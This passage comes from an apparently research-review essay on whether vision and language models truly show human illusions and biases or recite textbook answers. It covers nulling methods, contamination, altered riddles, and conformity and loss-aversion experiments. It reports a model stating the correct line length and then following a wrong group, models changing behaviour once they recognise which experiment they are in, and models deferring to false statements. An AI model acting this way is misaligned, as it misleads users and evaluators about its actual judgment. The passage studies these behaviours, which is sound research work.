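Sonnet's D averaged 0.85 but varied widely between figures. With thinking on, it was at least 0.88 for nine of the 13 two-sided figures, including the Müller-Lyer lines and the Ebbinghaus discs, and about 0.5 for the Ponzo, Jastrow and vertical-horizontal figures. Textbooks usually draw the Ponzo figure with its lines converging toward the top and say that the upper bar looks longer. A model that gave this answer for every drawing would get a D of 0.5, so Sonnet may have been repeating the textbook answer. The drawings may also have been weak. Watanabe was unsure what the reversed vertical-horizontal figure should look like.

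In the color contrast illusion, where a patch's background changes its apparent color, Haiku's D at the neutral question was 0.00 with thinking off and 1.00 with it on. Distorted vision alone does not easily explain this change, because a distortion in how the model processes the image should be present before it starts to reason. Haiku may have worked out the expected answer while thinking, or it may have misread the question without thinking, for example by comparing the backgrounds. Sonnet's D after the true answer was 1.00 for seven figures even with thinking off.

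### Familiar figures and false statements

For five figures, the models gave the illusion answer even when the illusion was absent. In 94% to 100% of answers, they said that the controls for the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern moved or shimmered, and called the untwisted version of the Fraser spiral a spiral. They reported a triangle in 90% to 100% of answers about the Kanizsa control, whose notches face outward. Sonnet reported a triangle more often for this control than for the real illusion. In a check before the main experiment, the models named the illusion and its typical answer in their summarized thinking before they replied. The models were giving stock answers, much like those Ullman found with illusion-illusions.

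Results for the fifth figure, the rotating snakes, were mixed. The figure consists of rings of light and dark patches that seem to turn. In the control, the order of the patches alternates and people see no movement, but the models reported rotation in 92% to 100% of answers. On the illusion images, Haiku named the same direction whatever the order of the patches. Sonnet with thinking named the direction that the order predicts, with a D of 0.99 at the neutral question. The figure's general look was enough for Sonnet to report movement, but the direction it reported depended on the details of the picture.

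The false statement at rung −1 tests whether models just go along with the prompt. For the two-sided illusions, Watanabe told them that the side opposite the illusion was slightly larger, longer or lighter, and asked which side looked that way. Side answers still favored the illusion, with a D between 0.81 and 0.87. On the controls, which had no inducers and where he chose the false side at random, Sonnet named the side in the statement in 84% of its side answers, so it tended to contradict the statement only when inducers were present.

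The same result is much weaker evidence for Haiku without thinking. On the controls, 69% of its side answers contradicted the statement, apparently because it took "Even so" to signal a contrast. On the illusion images, the side opposite the false statement is always the illusion side, so contradicting the statement at the same rate would by itself produce a D of about 0.69.

Sonnet's answers on the controls also show that what it reads can affect its reports of how things look. A person looking at two equal lines might defer to the experimenter in the same way. Sonnet resisted the false remark on the illusion images, and a model that predicts people's answers should do the same, because people would still see the illusion after hearing the remark.

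### Rules about what people see

For the figures with a high D, Watanabe's new drawings and reversed inducers rule out a fixed stock answer, such as "the top line looks longer", but the model could still be applying a learned rule. For the Müller-Lyer figure, the rule is that the line whose fins spread outward looks longer. A model that has learned this rule and can detect which way the fins point will get a D of 1.00 without comparing the lines. A high D therefore shows only that the model's answers match the directions expected from published research, which may well have been in its training data.

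Experiments with dogs show how following a rule about an image's features can look like seeing an illusion. In *Truth is in the eye of the beholder*, dogs that had learned to choose between lines by length seemed at first to see the Müller-Lyer illusion as people do. The researchers then paired a finned line with a plain line of equal length. If the dogs saw the illusion, reversing the fins should have switched their preference, because the direction of the fins determines whether the finned line looks longer or shorter. But the dogs chose the plain line 72% of the time with the fins pointing one way and 77% with the fins pointing the other way, so they had been responding to features of the figure.

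A model can also have the wrong rule for how an illusion looks to people. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 occasionally chose the Ebbinghaus disc among the large circles and explained that it looked larger, the opposite of what most people see. The study treats this as strong evidence that the surrounding circles drove the choice. That may be right, but a misremembered rule would produce the same explanation. Kimi also sometimes identified the checker-shadow illusion and said that its two squares were the same color, yet it favored one of them in 35 of 50 trials. Without a reversed version of the picture, the result could mean either that the illusion persisted or that Kimi preferred one label.

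Watanabe leaves the question open, and the ladder was unlikely to settle it. People's answers about how an image looks do not change when they learn the truth, so predictions of those answers should not change either.

### Why "same" does not show that the model measured

The physical-fact question seems to offer better evidence, since the models rarely gave the illusion answer to it. But for the two-sided illusions, the correct answer was always "same", which is also the textbook answer, so the models could have either compared the lines accurately despite the fins or recalled the answer. GPT-5 seems to have relied on recall for some of the figures in Sun and colleagues' VI-Probe.

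Watanabe argues that the models could see the relevant differences, because all except Haiku without thinking nearly always detected a real 10% difference. But he put these differences only in control images, which lacked the inducers, and he reports answers to the neutral question about how the image looks, not the question about physical fact. The results therefore show that three of the four settings could compare two plain lines, but not that any could compare the same lines with fins attached.

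This also limits what rung 6 adds. On the illusion images, the models already answered "same" when asked for the physical fact, so the true statement added little new information. It would be better to use a statement that changes what the model says about the fact. After the false statement, for example, an experimenter could ask which line is actually longer as well as which looks longer. If the statement changed only the answer about actual length, that would be a clearer dissociation, though a model that predicts people's responses could still produce it.

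In an earlier experiment, *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024) put color illusions in realistic scenes, where a model is less likely to recognize them. They generated 19,000 images, half of them with illusions, and had five people check each one. They then asked a group of open models about the colors "based on pixel values" or "based on human perception". The choice of phrase made no significant difference. The models' accuracy fell sharply on the illusion images, where many answers matched what people saw even when the question was about pixels. In both model families compared by size, larger models gave more of these human-like answers.

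This is the opposite of Watanabe's result at rung 2, and it suggests that "same" may be harder to produce when the picture is not a famous figure. But the training may have contributed. To ensure that the models could compare colors, Mao and colleagues first trained them on images without illusions, randomly adding one of the two phrases or neither. In those images, the pixels and human perception give the same answer, so the models could have learned to ignore the phrase. Many of the models' errors also matched neither the pixels nor human perception.

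### Finding the difference that cancels the illusion

Watanabe's design lacks an experiment that varies a real difference while leaving the inducers in place, for example by enlarging the Ebbinghaus disc among the large circles until the two discs look equal. This is the *cancellation* or nulling method, and the size difference at which the discs look equal is the *point of subjective equality*. This difference gives the illusion's strength as a percentage of the disc's size, whereas D gives only the illusion's direction.

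Jastrzębowska, Ozkirli and colleagues (2026), in *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?*, tested 30 people on 13 illusions by having them adjust part of each figure with a mouse. A model can instead choose between two discs in a series of drawings. Neither method depends on the word "looks". *The Perception of the Müller-Lyer Visual Illusion in Schizophrenics and Non-human Primates* describes training monkeys to touch the shorter of two lines, then finding the difference in length at which their performance fell to chance.

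Suppose that small circles surround the left disc, and let x be the percentage by which the right disc is really larger. If the model must answer "left" or "right", a common way to describe its answers is the curve

P(left) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^((x − m)/s))

where m is the point of subjective equality and s is how gradually the answers change. If m is 6 and s is 2, the model says "left" 95% of the time when the discs are equal, 50% when the right one is 6% larger and 5% when it is 12% larger. Averaging m over each drawing and its mirror image removes the effect of a preference for one side.

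The next table gives the value of m that each kind of system should produce if the illusion has a strength of 6% in people. The numbers are illustrative.

| System | "Which looks bigger?" | "Which is bigger?" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject to the illusion, with no way to correct for it | 6% | 6% |
| Subject to the illusion, but able to measure | 6% | 0% |
| Measures the discs and predicts people accurately | 6% | 0% |
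| Measures the discs and has a rule that small circles make a disc look bigger | No consistent value near 6% | 0% |

The simple rule fails this test because it gives the direction of the effect but not its size. A model using it would keep saying that the left disc looks bigger well past the size at which people start choosing the right one, or would switch at some arbitrary size. The test still can't separate a susceptible system that can measure from an accurate predictor, because their rows match. A shift in the answers about fact would be informative, though. If a model said that the discs were equal when the right one was 6% larger, and that the left was bigger when they were equal, recall could not explain its answers. It might still have interpreted the question as being about how the discs look.

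Allowing "same" as an answer would help detect recitation. A model that relies on recalling that the discs are equal until the difference becomes obvious should answer "same" over a range that extends about equally far in both directions, perhaps from 20% smaller to 20% larger. An illusion shifts the middle of that range, for example to between 4% and 8% larger. The experimenter therefore has to enlarge each disc in turn.

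In a related experiment, *Quantifying Semantic Priors vs Visual Evidence in Visual Language Models* varies how much a picture resembles a known illusion and how strong the contrary visual evidence is, then fits curves to the models' answers. The evidence had to be several times stronger to partly offset the models' priors. This measures how strongly the models favor the expected answer, not how large a disc looks.

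The method works on current models. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the relative sizes of two circles in small steps, and in another task found the point at which models switched between calling a shape angular and round. An experimenter would only have to add the rings. The wording of the question can affect the estimates, so they should come from many versions of it. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) averaged over 25 versions when comparing how well models and people detect faint patterns.

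*BRI3L* (2024) measured how much darker a patch with a gray value of 150 looked to people in four brightness illusions. It looked 49 gray levels darker in White's effect, 35 in simultaneous contrast, 33 in a grid illusion and 27 in a pattern of gratings. A model that had learned only which patch looks darker would probably not match these amounts. The comparison between models and people should cover each illusion separately, because Jastrzębowska and colleagues found that a person's susceptibility to one illusion only weakly predicts their susceptibility to most others. It should also use new drawings and unpublished human results, so that the model cannot have learned the amounts from a paper. Watanabe's drawing program can produce new drawings because it lets the user vary details such as the length and angle of the fins.

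A model that accurately predicts people's answers could still match them on every drawing without being subject to the illusion. One way to get closer to the model's own processing is to examine its internal activity instead of its answers. *MindSet* (2024), a set of tests for image-processing networks, proposes training a simple program, called a decoder, to estimate a line's length from a network's internal activity, using images in which the fins are scattered away from the line. The researcher then applies the decoder to intact Müller-Lyer figures. If the network has a human-like illusion, the decoder should overestimate lines with outward fins and underestimate those with inward fins, and the errors should grow as the fins' angle gets sharper. In a vision-language model, such errors in the image encoder would show that the fins had distorted the information about length before it reached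 the language model. The researcher would still have to show that the model's answers depend on that information.

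## Rewriting a famous experiment and withholding its name

Text models can recognize famous psychology experiments. In the Asian disease problem, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1981, 600 lives are at risk and the reader chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble. Most people choose the certain outcome when it is described as saving 200 people, but most choose the gamble when the same outcome is described as 400 people dying. Psychologists call this a framing effect. Textbooks reprint the problem along with the percentage of people who chose each option, so a model that shows the same pattern may be reproducing its training data.

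A test is *contaminated* if its questions or answers were in the model's training text. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models on four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall the items, apply the scoring rules and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

### Four versions of one experiment

An experimenter can name the experiment in the prompt or present it as a routine task. The experimenter can also keep the textbook content or replace it with invented content that has the same structure, such as a shipping failure instead of a disease. These two choices give four versions, and the table shows in which of them each explanation predicts the human effect.

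| Explanation | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject to the bias | effect | effect | effect | effect |
| Repeats the published result when it recognizes the content | effect | effect | none | none |
| Models the bias and acts like a participant when told which experiment it is in | none | effect | none | effect |
| Models the bias, recognizes the design unaided and acts like a participant | effect | effect | effect | effect |
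| Subject to the bias, but avoids the error when it recognizes the test | none | none | effect | none |
| Not subject to the bias and not acting | none | none | none | none |

The unnamed version with invented content gives a model the fewest clues to which experiment it is, so a bias effect in that version is the best evidence that the model is subject to the bias. That evidence is not conclusive, because a model may still recognize the experiment from its structure. Finding no effect is also inconclusive, because a model that always recognized the test and avoided the error would look the same as one without the bias.

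### PsyAgentBench

Bose used this design in PsyAgentBench, a set of classic experiments described in an August 2026 preprint with data from 41,904 trials. In the Asch experiment, five scripted participants wrote the same wrong answer into a shared transcript before the model answered. The invented version replaced the lines with strings of symbols. Bose ran this experiment on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, all of which anyone can download. The other experiments used only gpt-oss-120B.

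One of them tested *anchoring*, in which an estimate shifts toward a number mentioned beforehand. The anchoring index is 0 if the number has no effect and 1 if the estimate moves as far as the number does. Another tested the *sunk cost effect*, the tendency to continue a project because of what it has already cost. The table gives the results for gpt-oss-120B. The framing and sunk cost figures are differences in percentage points between two wordings of a problem.

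| Effect | People | Textbook, unnamed | Textbook, named | Invented, unnamed | Invented, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 37% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Anchoring index | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing | 50 | 2.0 | 61.9 | 1.9 | 78.7 |
| Sunk cost | 35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The conformity results are consistent with a model acting like a participant once it knows which experiment it is in. In some of its conforming answers, gpt-oss-120B gave the correct length and then wrote that it would follow the group. If this explanation is accurate, it had not misjudged the lines. Some of Asch's participants also went along with a group they knew to be wrong, but nobody had told them the experiment was about conformity. The two Llama models almost never conformed in any of the four versions.

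The framing effect also appeared only when the prompt named the experiment, but it was stronger with invented content (78.7 points) than with the textbook problem (61.9 points). If gpt-oss-120B had been repeating the published percentages, the effect should have been stronger with the textbook problem. It may instead have learned the general rule that people in framing experiments choose differently for gains and losses. The difference is weak evidence of anything more, because Bose used only one scenario of each kind.

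The name made almost no difference to anchoring. When the question was about a real quantity, the model gave the answer it had learned, regardless of the anchor. When the question was about an invented commodity, the model roughly repeated the anchor. This may be a sensible guess rather than an extreme bias, because the anchor was the only information the model had about the quantity. A person who has never heard of an object and sees the figure 40 kg next to it might also guess 40 kg.

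Replacing the content had therefore changed the information available to the model as well as what it could recognize. Bose suggests using quantities about which the model has different amounts of information, since people are pulled partway toward an anchor even when they have some knowledge. Another solution is to make the anchor plainly uninformative. Tversky and Kahneman did this by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants. If a model's estimates followed a plainly random number, that would be an error.

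The absence of a sunk cost effect is also less informative than it looks, because the scenarios nearly gave away the answer by stating that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. A difference of exactly zero over 160 trials per condition suggests that the model gave the same answer every time, regardless of past spending. The unnamed framing problems were similarly limited, since gpt-oss-120B almost always took the certain option under both wordings. As with other gambles, varying the payoffs in small steps would give a more sensitive test.

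In a fifth experiment, the model was asked to divide points between members of two arbitrary groups, a task in which people favor their own group. It often refused. Naming the experiment raised refusals from 14% to 24% with the textbook groups but lowered them from 19% to 10% with invented ones. The remaining answers come from a different selection of trials in each version, so comparing favoritism between versions is unreliable.

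### Adding a personality

Bose repeated the experiments with a sentence describing the model as either warm, cooperative and concerned with group harmony, or skeptical, independent-minded and comfortable disagreeing.

With the agreeable personality and the experiment named, Llama 3.3 70B conformed in 46.2% of trials with the textbook lines but only 3.8% with the invented symbols. One would expect this gap if it was recalling the Asch experiment in particular. The rate for gpt-oss-120B fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%, which suggests it had a more general idea of how to conform.

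Invented content can also change a task's difficulty. The Llama models got up to 10% of the symbol problems wrong even without a group, and Bose only partly corrects for this. The error is too small to explain a fall of more than 42 points, but it could distort comparisons between models.

The personality descriptions probably worked partly as instructions, like the roles in the earlier studies of risky choice. Telling a model that it values group harmony is close to telling it to agree with the group. The skeptical description eliminated conformity in all three models. It also reversed the named framing effect in gpt-oss-120B, which ran 32 points in the wrong direction with the textbook content and 46 with the invented content. That looks more like playing a contrarian participant than having a weaker bias.

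### What the name tells the model

Naming an experiment may have the same problem as describing a personality. The phrase "Asch conformity experiment" contains the word "conformity", so a model could respond to the word without recognizing the experiment. In Orne's terms, the name is an unusually explicit demand characteristic.

*Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) cites a test by Mummolo and Peterson (2019) with more than 12,000 participants, in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the effects. By contrast, gpt-oss-120B showed no effect without the experiment's name and a larger effect than people show when given the name. These were different kinds of experiment, but the results suggest that naming the test affects some models much more than it affects people.

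Bose proposes using the wrong name as a control, for example by calling the line task an anchoring experiment. If the model still conformed, being told that it was in a psychology experiment would be enough to produce the effect. If it stopped conforming, the particular name would matter. A prompt that named the experiment only as "Asch's 1956 study" would also help, because the model would have to recall what Asch found.

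Even without these controls, the named framing result shows that gpt-oss-120B can model the bias to some extent. The word "framing" does not indicate which wording should favor the gamble, and the model got the direction right in an unfamiliar scenario. However, it exaggerated the size of the effect, so it did not predict people's responses accurately.

### Unnamed experiments that models still recognize

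A model may still recognize an experiment when its name is withheld. The September 2026 revision of *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reviewed 576 published simulations of social behavior. Six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, correctly inferred a simulation's purpose from its instructions in 65.2% of cases, and in about 84% of cases for studies of conformity and peer influence. Older models did so in 50.8% of cases in a smaller pilot review, so the problem seems to be growing as models improve.

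Disguising an experiment's purpose can change the task as well as the results. One of the simulations tested whether relationships among three models settle into patterns such as "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". When the prompt listed who was friends with whom, 60.7% of the groups ended in such a pattern. When the models had to infer the relationships from conversation, the figure fell to 34.4%. *The PIMMUR Principles* attributes the higher figure largely to models recognizing the theory. However, the models in the disguised version also had less information about who their friends' enemies were, which could also explain the drop.

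A model that can identify an experiment when asked may not recognize it otherwise, or may recognize it without using that knowledge. This was the subject of a dispute about a coordination game in which pairs of models from a larger group chose words and earned points for matching. The whole group eventually settled on one word. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, described the game to 14 models, and most recognized it and knew the best strategy. They argue that the models could have been reproducing known findings, and that replacing the words with unusual symbols would not hide the game's structure.

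Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), who ran the game, disagree in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They point out that recognizing a game does not prove that the recognition drives the behavior, and that the literature does not specify which of two equivalent words a group will choose. They accept that contamination is a greater concern for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer. In their informal tests in 2024, most models attributed their choices to existing research.

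The reply suggests that it is useful to test for bias with an outcome that a model cannot look up even if it knows the experiment. The direction of most classic biases is too well known for this, but their size under new conditions is harder to know in advance.

### Framing without a name

Other models show strong framing effects without being told that they are in an experiment. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) tested models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick without extended reasoning. They worded four scenarios, about a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, as both gains and losses. The loss wording lowered the rate at which the models chose the certain option by 27 to 79 points.

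This differs sharply from the two-point effect in gpt-oss-120B. One likely reason is that gpt-oss-120B is a reasoning model. *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, which used gambles that resembled the classic ones without copying them, also found that reasoning models were less affected by framing. The conversational models in that study were even more sensitive to framing than people, so accurately predicting human choices would not explain their answers, though they might have been following an exaggerated rule about how people choose.

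Chandramouli and Gernand also found a sign that models respond differently to the famous problem. In another part of the experiment, the models could read up to four cards with details about the options before choosing. With cards, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o chose the certain option at least 96.7% of the time in every scenario except the outbreak worded in terms of deaths, where they chose it 73% and 66% of the time, respectively. Excluding the outbreak scenarios, their framing effects were at most three points. The models may have recognized the Asian disease problem, or the mention of deaths may have affected their choices. The cards mostly favored the certain option, which could have hidden a framing effect in the less familiar scenarios.

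When Chandramouli and Gernand paraphrased the original scenarios, the framing effect without cards varied by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model. The 17-point difference Bose found between one textbook scenario and one invented scenario could therefore come from the wording alone.

Using many new scenarios reduces this problem, but the textbook versions are still needed for comparison. *The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper et al., 2025) tested 45 models on scenarios built from 220 new templates and found biased answers in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. It did not include the classic versions, so the results do not show how much familiarity adds to the rate of biased answers. Guessing between two options would also produce a biased answer about half the time.

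*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that a minor variation on a task in the training text may itself count as contamination. A rewrite that changes the disease to a storm but keeps 600 units at risk and a one-in-three chance leaves much of the original problem intact.

### Familiar puzzles with new answers

Altered puzzles, the text equivalent of altered images, provide more direct evidence that familiar text can trigger a stock answer.

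*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) removes the trick from 30 riddles. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered with extended reasoning off.

| Group | Original riddles | Altered riddles |
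|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models had looked for a trick in 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles. The question "How is this possible?" encouraged this by suggesting that something needs explaining, but people read the same words and usually gave the plain answer. The comparison is not entirely even, because Fascendini and colleagues excluded the few trials in which people already knew the riddle. People who had memorized the riddles might also make the models' mistake, as Ullman suggested for people who know the checker-shadow figure.

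A further test links the errors to memory. Fascendini and colleagues gave the models the first 40% of each original riddle and asked them to continue it word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model remembered a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. A general weakness at reasoning would have made both versions harder.

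Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, found the same kind of failure with 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles. Leading models were almost perfect on the originals but did worse than people on the variations, often repeating the old solution. Reasoning first does not always prevent this. One example in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) changed a famous rabbit-breeding puzzle so that the first pair was permanently infertile. A reasoning model treated this as "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual growing population.

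The failure rates depend on how researchers choose the puzzles. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) instructed the people altering the puzzles to check that large models still gave the original answer, and to try another change if they did not. Puzzles selected this way can show that the failure occurs, but they will overstate how common it is.

In *How Reliable Are LLMs When It Comes to Playing Dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) disguised well-known probability paradoxes without changing their answers, and also included one problem whose answer they had reversed. The disguises lowered accuracy by more than 20% on average, although some of the stronger models still recognized the originals.

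The reversed problem was based on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat. Switching to the remaining door wins the car two times in three. In the new version, the doors hide a car, an ordinary sheep and a valuable sheep, and the contestant wants the valuable sheep. The host cannot tell the sheep apart and opens a door to reveal a sheep, which turns out to be the ordinary one.

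If the contestant has picked the valuable sheep, the host must reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant has picked the car, the host reveals the ordinary sheep only half the time. If the contestant has picked the ordinary sheep, the host cannot reveal it. So when the host reveals the ordinary sheep, the contestant is twice as likely to have picked the valuable sheep as the car, and keeping the first door wins the valuable sheep two times in three. Several models still recommended switching.

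These puzzles do not test for human biases, but experimenters could alter bias tests in the same way. In the Asian disease problem, they could raise the gamble's chance of saving all 600 people from one in three to nine in ten. Most people would presumably then take the gamble under either wording. If a model still chose to save 200 people for certain when the options were described as lives saved, but took the gamble when they were described as deaths, it would probably be repeating the published pattern. Experimenters would need human answers to the altered problem to confirm this.

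## Adding reports of human behavior and removing the biasing information

When a prompt names a famous experiment, the model has to recall what people did in it. An experimenter can instead describe people's behavior in the prompt and see whether the model's own choices shift to match, which shows whether information about people can bias its judgment. The experimenter can also remove a fact that should not matter, such as a loan applicant's race, and compare the answers with and without it to see how much that fact was already affecting the model's judgment.

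### Two currencies of equal value

Yechiam and Tarabeih invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, with an exchange rate of one to one. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that people nevertheless preferred Tenits, for example choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas, or, in half of the runs, that people preferred Tanas. The models then chose between a certain payment of 10, 8 or 5 units of one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability.

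The currencies are equal in value, so the lottery always pays the equivalent of 10 units. Accepting a certain 10 units instead loses nothing, while accepting a certain 5 loses half the money. In 37.5% of runs, the models accepted a certain 10 units in the currency people preferred but not in the other. They did the same with 5 units in 17% of runs.

Following people's preference is partly reasonable, because a currency that others value more may be more useful. Let t be the value of one Tana in Tenits. The lottery is worth 5 + 5t Tenits on average. Someone who would rather have 11 Tenits than 12 Tanas values a Tana at less than 11/12 of a Tenit. The lottery is therefore worth less than 10 Tenits to that person, so a guaranteed 10 Tenits is better. But a guaranteed 5 Tenits is better only if Tanas are almost worthless and the person also dislikes risk, and nothing in the reported choices suggests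 that.

In another version, people chose the larger amount, such as 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone who considered the currencies equal would do the same, so these choices reveal no preference. Both models still favored the currency people had chosen, about as strongly as before, and GPT-4o always wrote that people preferred it. The prompt may have encouraged this mistake by introducing the choices with the statement that people "tend to treat them differently". Yechiam and Tarabeih did not test whether human readers would draw the same conclusion. Still, GPT-4o's own choices matched its mistaken account of people, which is hard to explain if it had valued the currencies independently of that account.

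### Turning loss aversion up and down

Yechiam and Tarabeih next had the models accept or reject bets on a coin toss. Each bet paid $6 for tails and cost between $2 and $7 for heads. The answers give an estimate of the *loss aversion coefficient*, λ, which is how many times as heavily someone weighs a loss as an equal gain. A bet with a possible loss of L dollars is worth taking if

½ × 6 > ½ × λ × L, or equivalently L < 6 ÷ λ.

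If a model accepts the bet with a $4 loss but rejects the one with a $5 loss, its limit lies between $4 and $5, so λ is between 6/5 and 6/4. Yechiam and Tarabeih use the average, 1.35.

Because the losses go up in whole dollars, a model that weighs gains and losses equally does not get a λ of exactly 1. It should accept the bet with a $5 loss and reject the one with a $7 loss, but the $6 bet breaks even, so either answer is reasonable. Rejecting the $6 bet gives a λ of 1.10, and accepting it gives 0.93.

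Before betting, the models read about a fictitious experiment in which people had faced the same bets. In one version people were loss averse, and 75% rejected the break-even bet. In the other they were gain-seeking, and 65% accepted it. The experiment had either 43 or 10,583 participants. The table shows the models' average λ.

| Model | Loss-averse people, 43 | Loss-averse people, 10,583 | Gain-seeking people, 43 | Gain-seeking people, 10,583 |
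|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.22 | 1.26 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.74 | 1.74 | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The description changed both models' choices, although other people's choices are no evidence about the value of a bet with known odds and payoffs. Siding with the majority on every bet would give scores of 1.75 for the loss-averse group (counting an even split at $3 as acceptance) and 0.93 for the gain-seeking one, and Qwen's scores are almost exactly these. Qwen may have been copying the answers in the prompt, or answering as another participant would. GPT-4o's choices shifted in the same direction, but much less.

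The number of participants made no significant difference. Yechiam and Tarabeih take this as a sign of shallow copying, since a small sample is less reliable. But 43 people are enough to tell these two groups apart, so a careful reader could have treated the small and large experiments alike. When 75% of 43 people reject a bet, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and the groups differed by 40 points on the break-even bet.

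The influence also depends on whether the experimenter presents the bets together or one at a time. When GPT-4o answered about all of them together, the described behavior affected only the break-even bet, where following people costs nothing.

### Answering from a scientific abstract

In their last study, Yechiam and Tarabeih replaced the fictitious experiment with real research. The models read the abstract of one of three reviews, which reported people's average λ as 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07. GPT-4o's λ was 1.09 without an abstract, 1.79 after the abstract with the highest average and 1.04 after the one with the lowest. Qwen's λ after the same two abstracts was 1.17 and 1.05. When GPT-4o read the full papers instead, its λ was 1.52 and 1.08.

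The prompt undermines this comparison because it told the models to answer using only the information provided, while the condition without an abstract had no such instruction. A model that followed the instruction had little to use except people's average behavior, so the task no longer tested its own judgment. A person with a λ of 1.96 would stop accepting bets just above $3, which gives a score of 1.75, close to GPT-4o's 1.79. GPT-4o seems to have applied the reported coefficient to new bets, which is evidence that it can model the bias. The fictitious experiment is better evidence about the models' own choices because its prompt did not include this instruction.

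A description of people can therefore change what a model chooses, but this does not show that a bias seen without a description comes from a description the model remembers. For loss aversion, most of the evidence is against this explanation. GPT-4o's 1.09 without an abstract is within the range expected of an unbiased model, even though its training text must have contained many accounts of loss aversion.

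Newer models give similar results. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose between gambles and certain amounts, using prompts that didn't describe people. The models' loss-aversion coefficients ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 and scattered around 1, while two prominent estimates for people are 2.25 and 1.96. Marks and Vollberg also asked the models how winning or losing various amounts would feel. When each amount appeared in a separate prompt, eight of the nine models rated the feeling of a gain as more intense than that of an equal loss, which is the opposite of what a model repeating the textbook account of loss aversion would do.

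However, the baseline varies with the task. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, GPT-4o's loss aversion in a repeated gambling task was comparable to that of 747 people. An experimenter has to measure a bias in the same task without the description before attributing the bias to it.

### Reports that tip a close decision

Current models also follow reports of what others chose, but selectively. In *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) had six models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini families fill in the blank in ten sentences, 100 times each. They then offered each model pairs of words along with two fillers. The model chose alone, and again after reading that up to ten other participants had all picked the word it had chosen less often.

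With ten participants, that word's share rose by 49 percentage points when the model had often written both words. When the model had never written the word, its share rose by 30 points if its meaning was close to that of the model's favorite, and did not rise if its meaning was far from it. Going from five participants to ten made little difference.

Following other people's word choices here need not be an error, because several words can fit a sentence and those choices are some evidence about which fits best. In Bose's unnamed version of the Asch experiment, models almost never followed the group when it was plainly wrong. Both results are consistent with a language model using reports to choose between answers that are already plausible to it, as GPT-4o seems to have done with the break-even bet.

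In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) sent 3,600 AI shopping agents to a simulated online grocery store. On average, agents that reasoned at length were less affected by default options but more affected by social influence. More reasoning should reduce careless mistakes, so the agents may instead have treated other shoppers' behavior as a reason to choose a product.

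Psychologists call this *informational influence*, in contrast to *normative influence*, in which a person goes along with a group to fit in. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) tests for normative influence by varying the social setting of a vote. But the prompt assigns the model an initial preference, so a changed vote may reveal little about the model's own judgment, as with the assigned choices in the false consensus experiment.

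### Removing race and gender

Adding a report introduces an influence that may be absent from ordinary use. An experimenter can measure an existing bias by removing its suspected cause. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller relative of the Qwen model that took the coin-toss bets. They used 65 decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, in which "yes" always favored the person. Each decision had eight versions with different combinations of race and gender, plus a *blinded* version that mentioned neither and referred to the person as "they".

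Christian and Mazor filled in every version from the same template, so the wording otherwise differed only in grammar. They had adapted the decisions from a 2023 dataset that a language model wrote without this control. In that dataset, 91% of the groups of prompts that should have differed only in race also differed in other words. For example, some 60-year-old military recruits were described as "young" and others as "elderly", depending on their race and gender.

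The models answered yes or no, and Christian and Mazor measured how strongly they leaned toward "yes" in logits:

logit = ln(probability of "yes" ÷ probability of "no")

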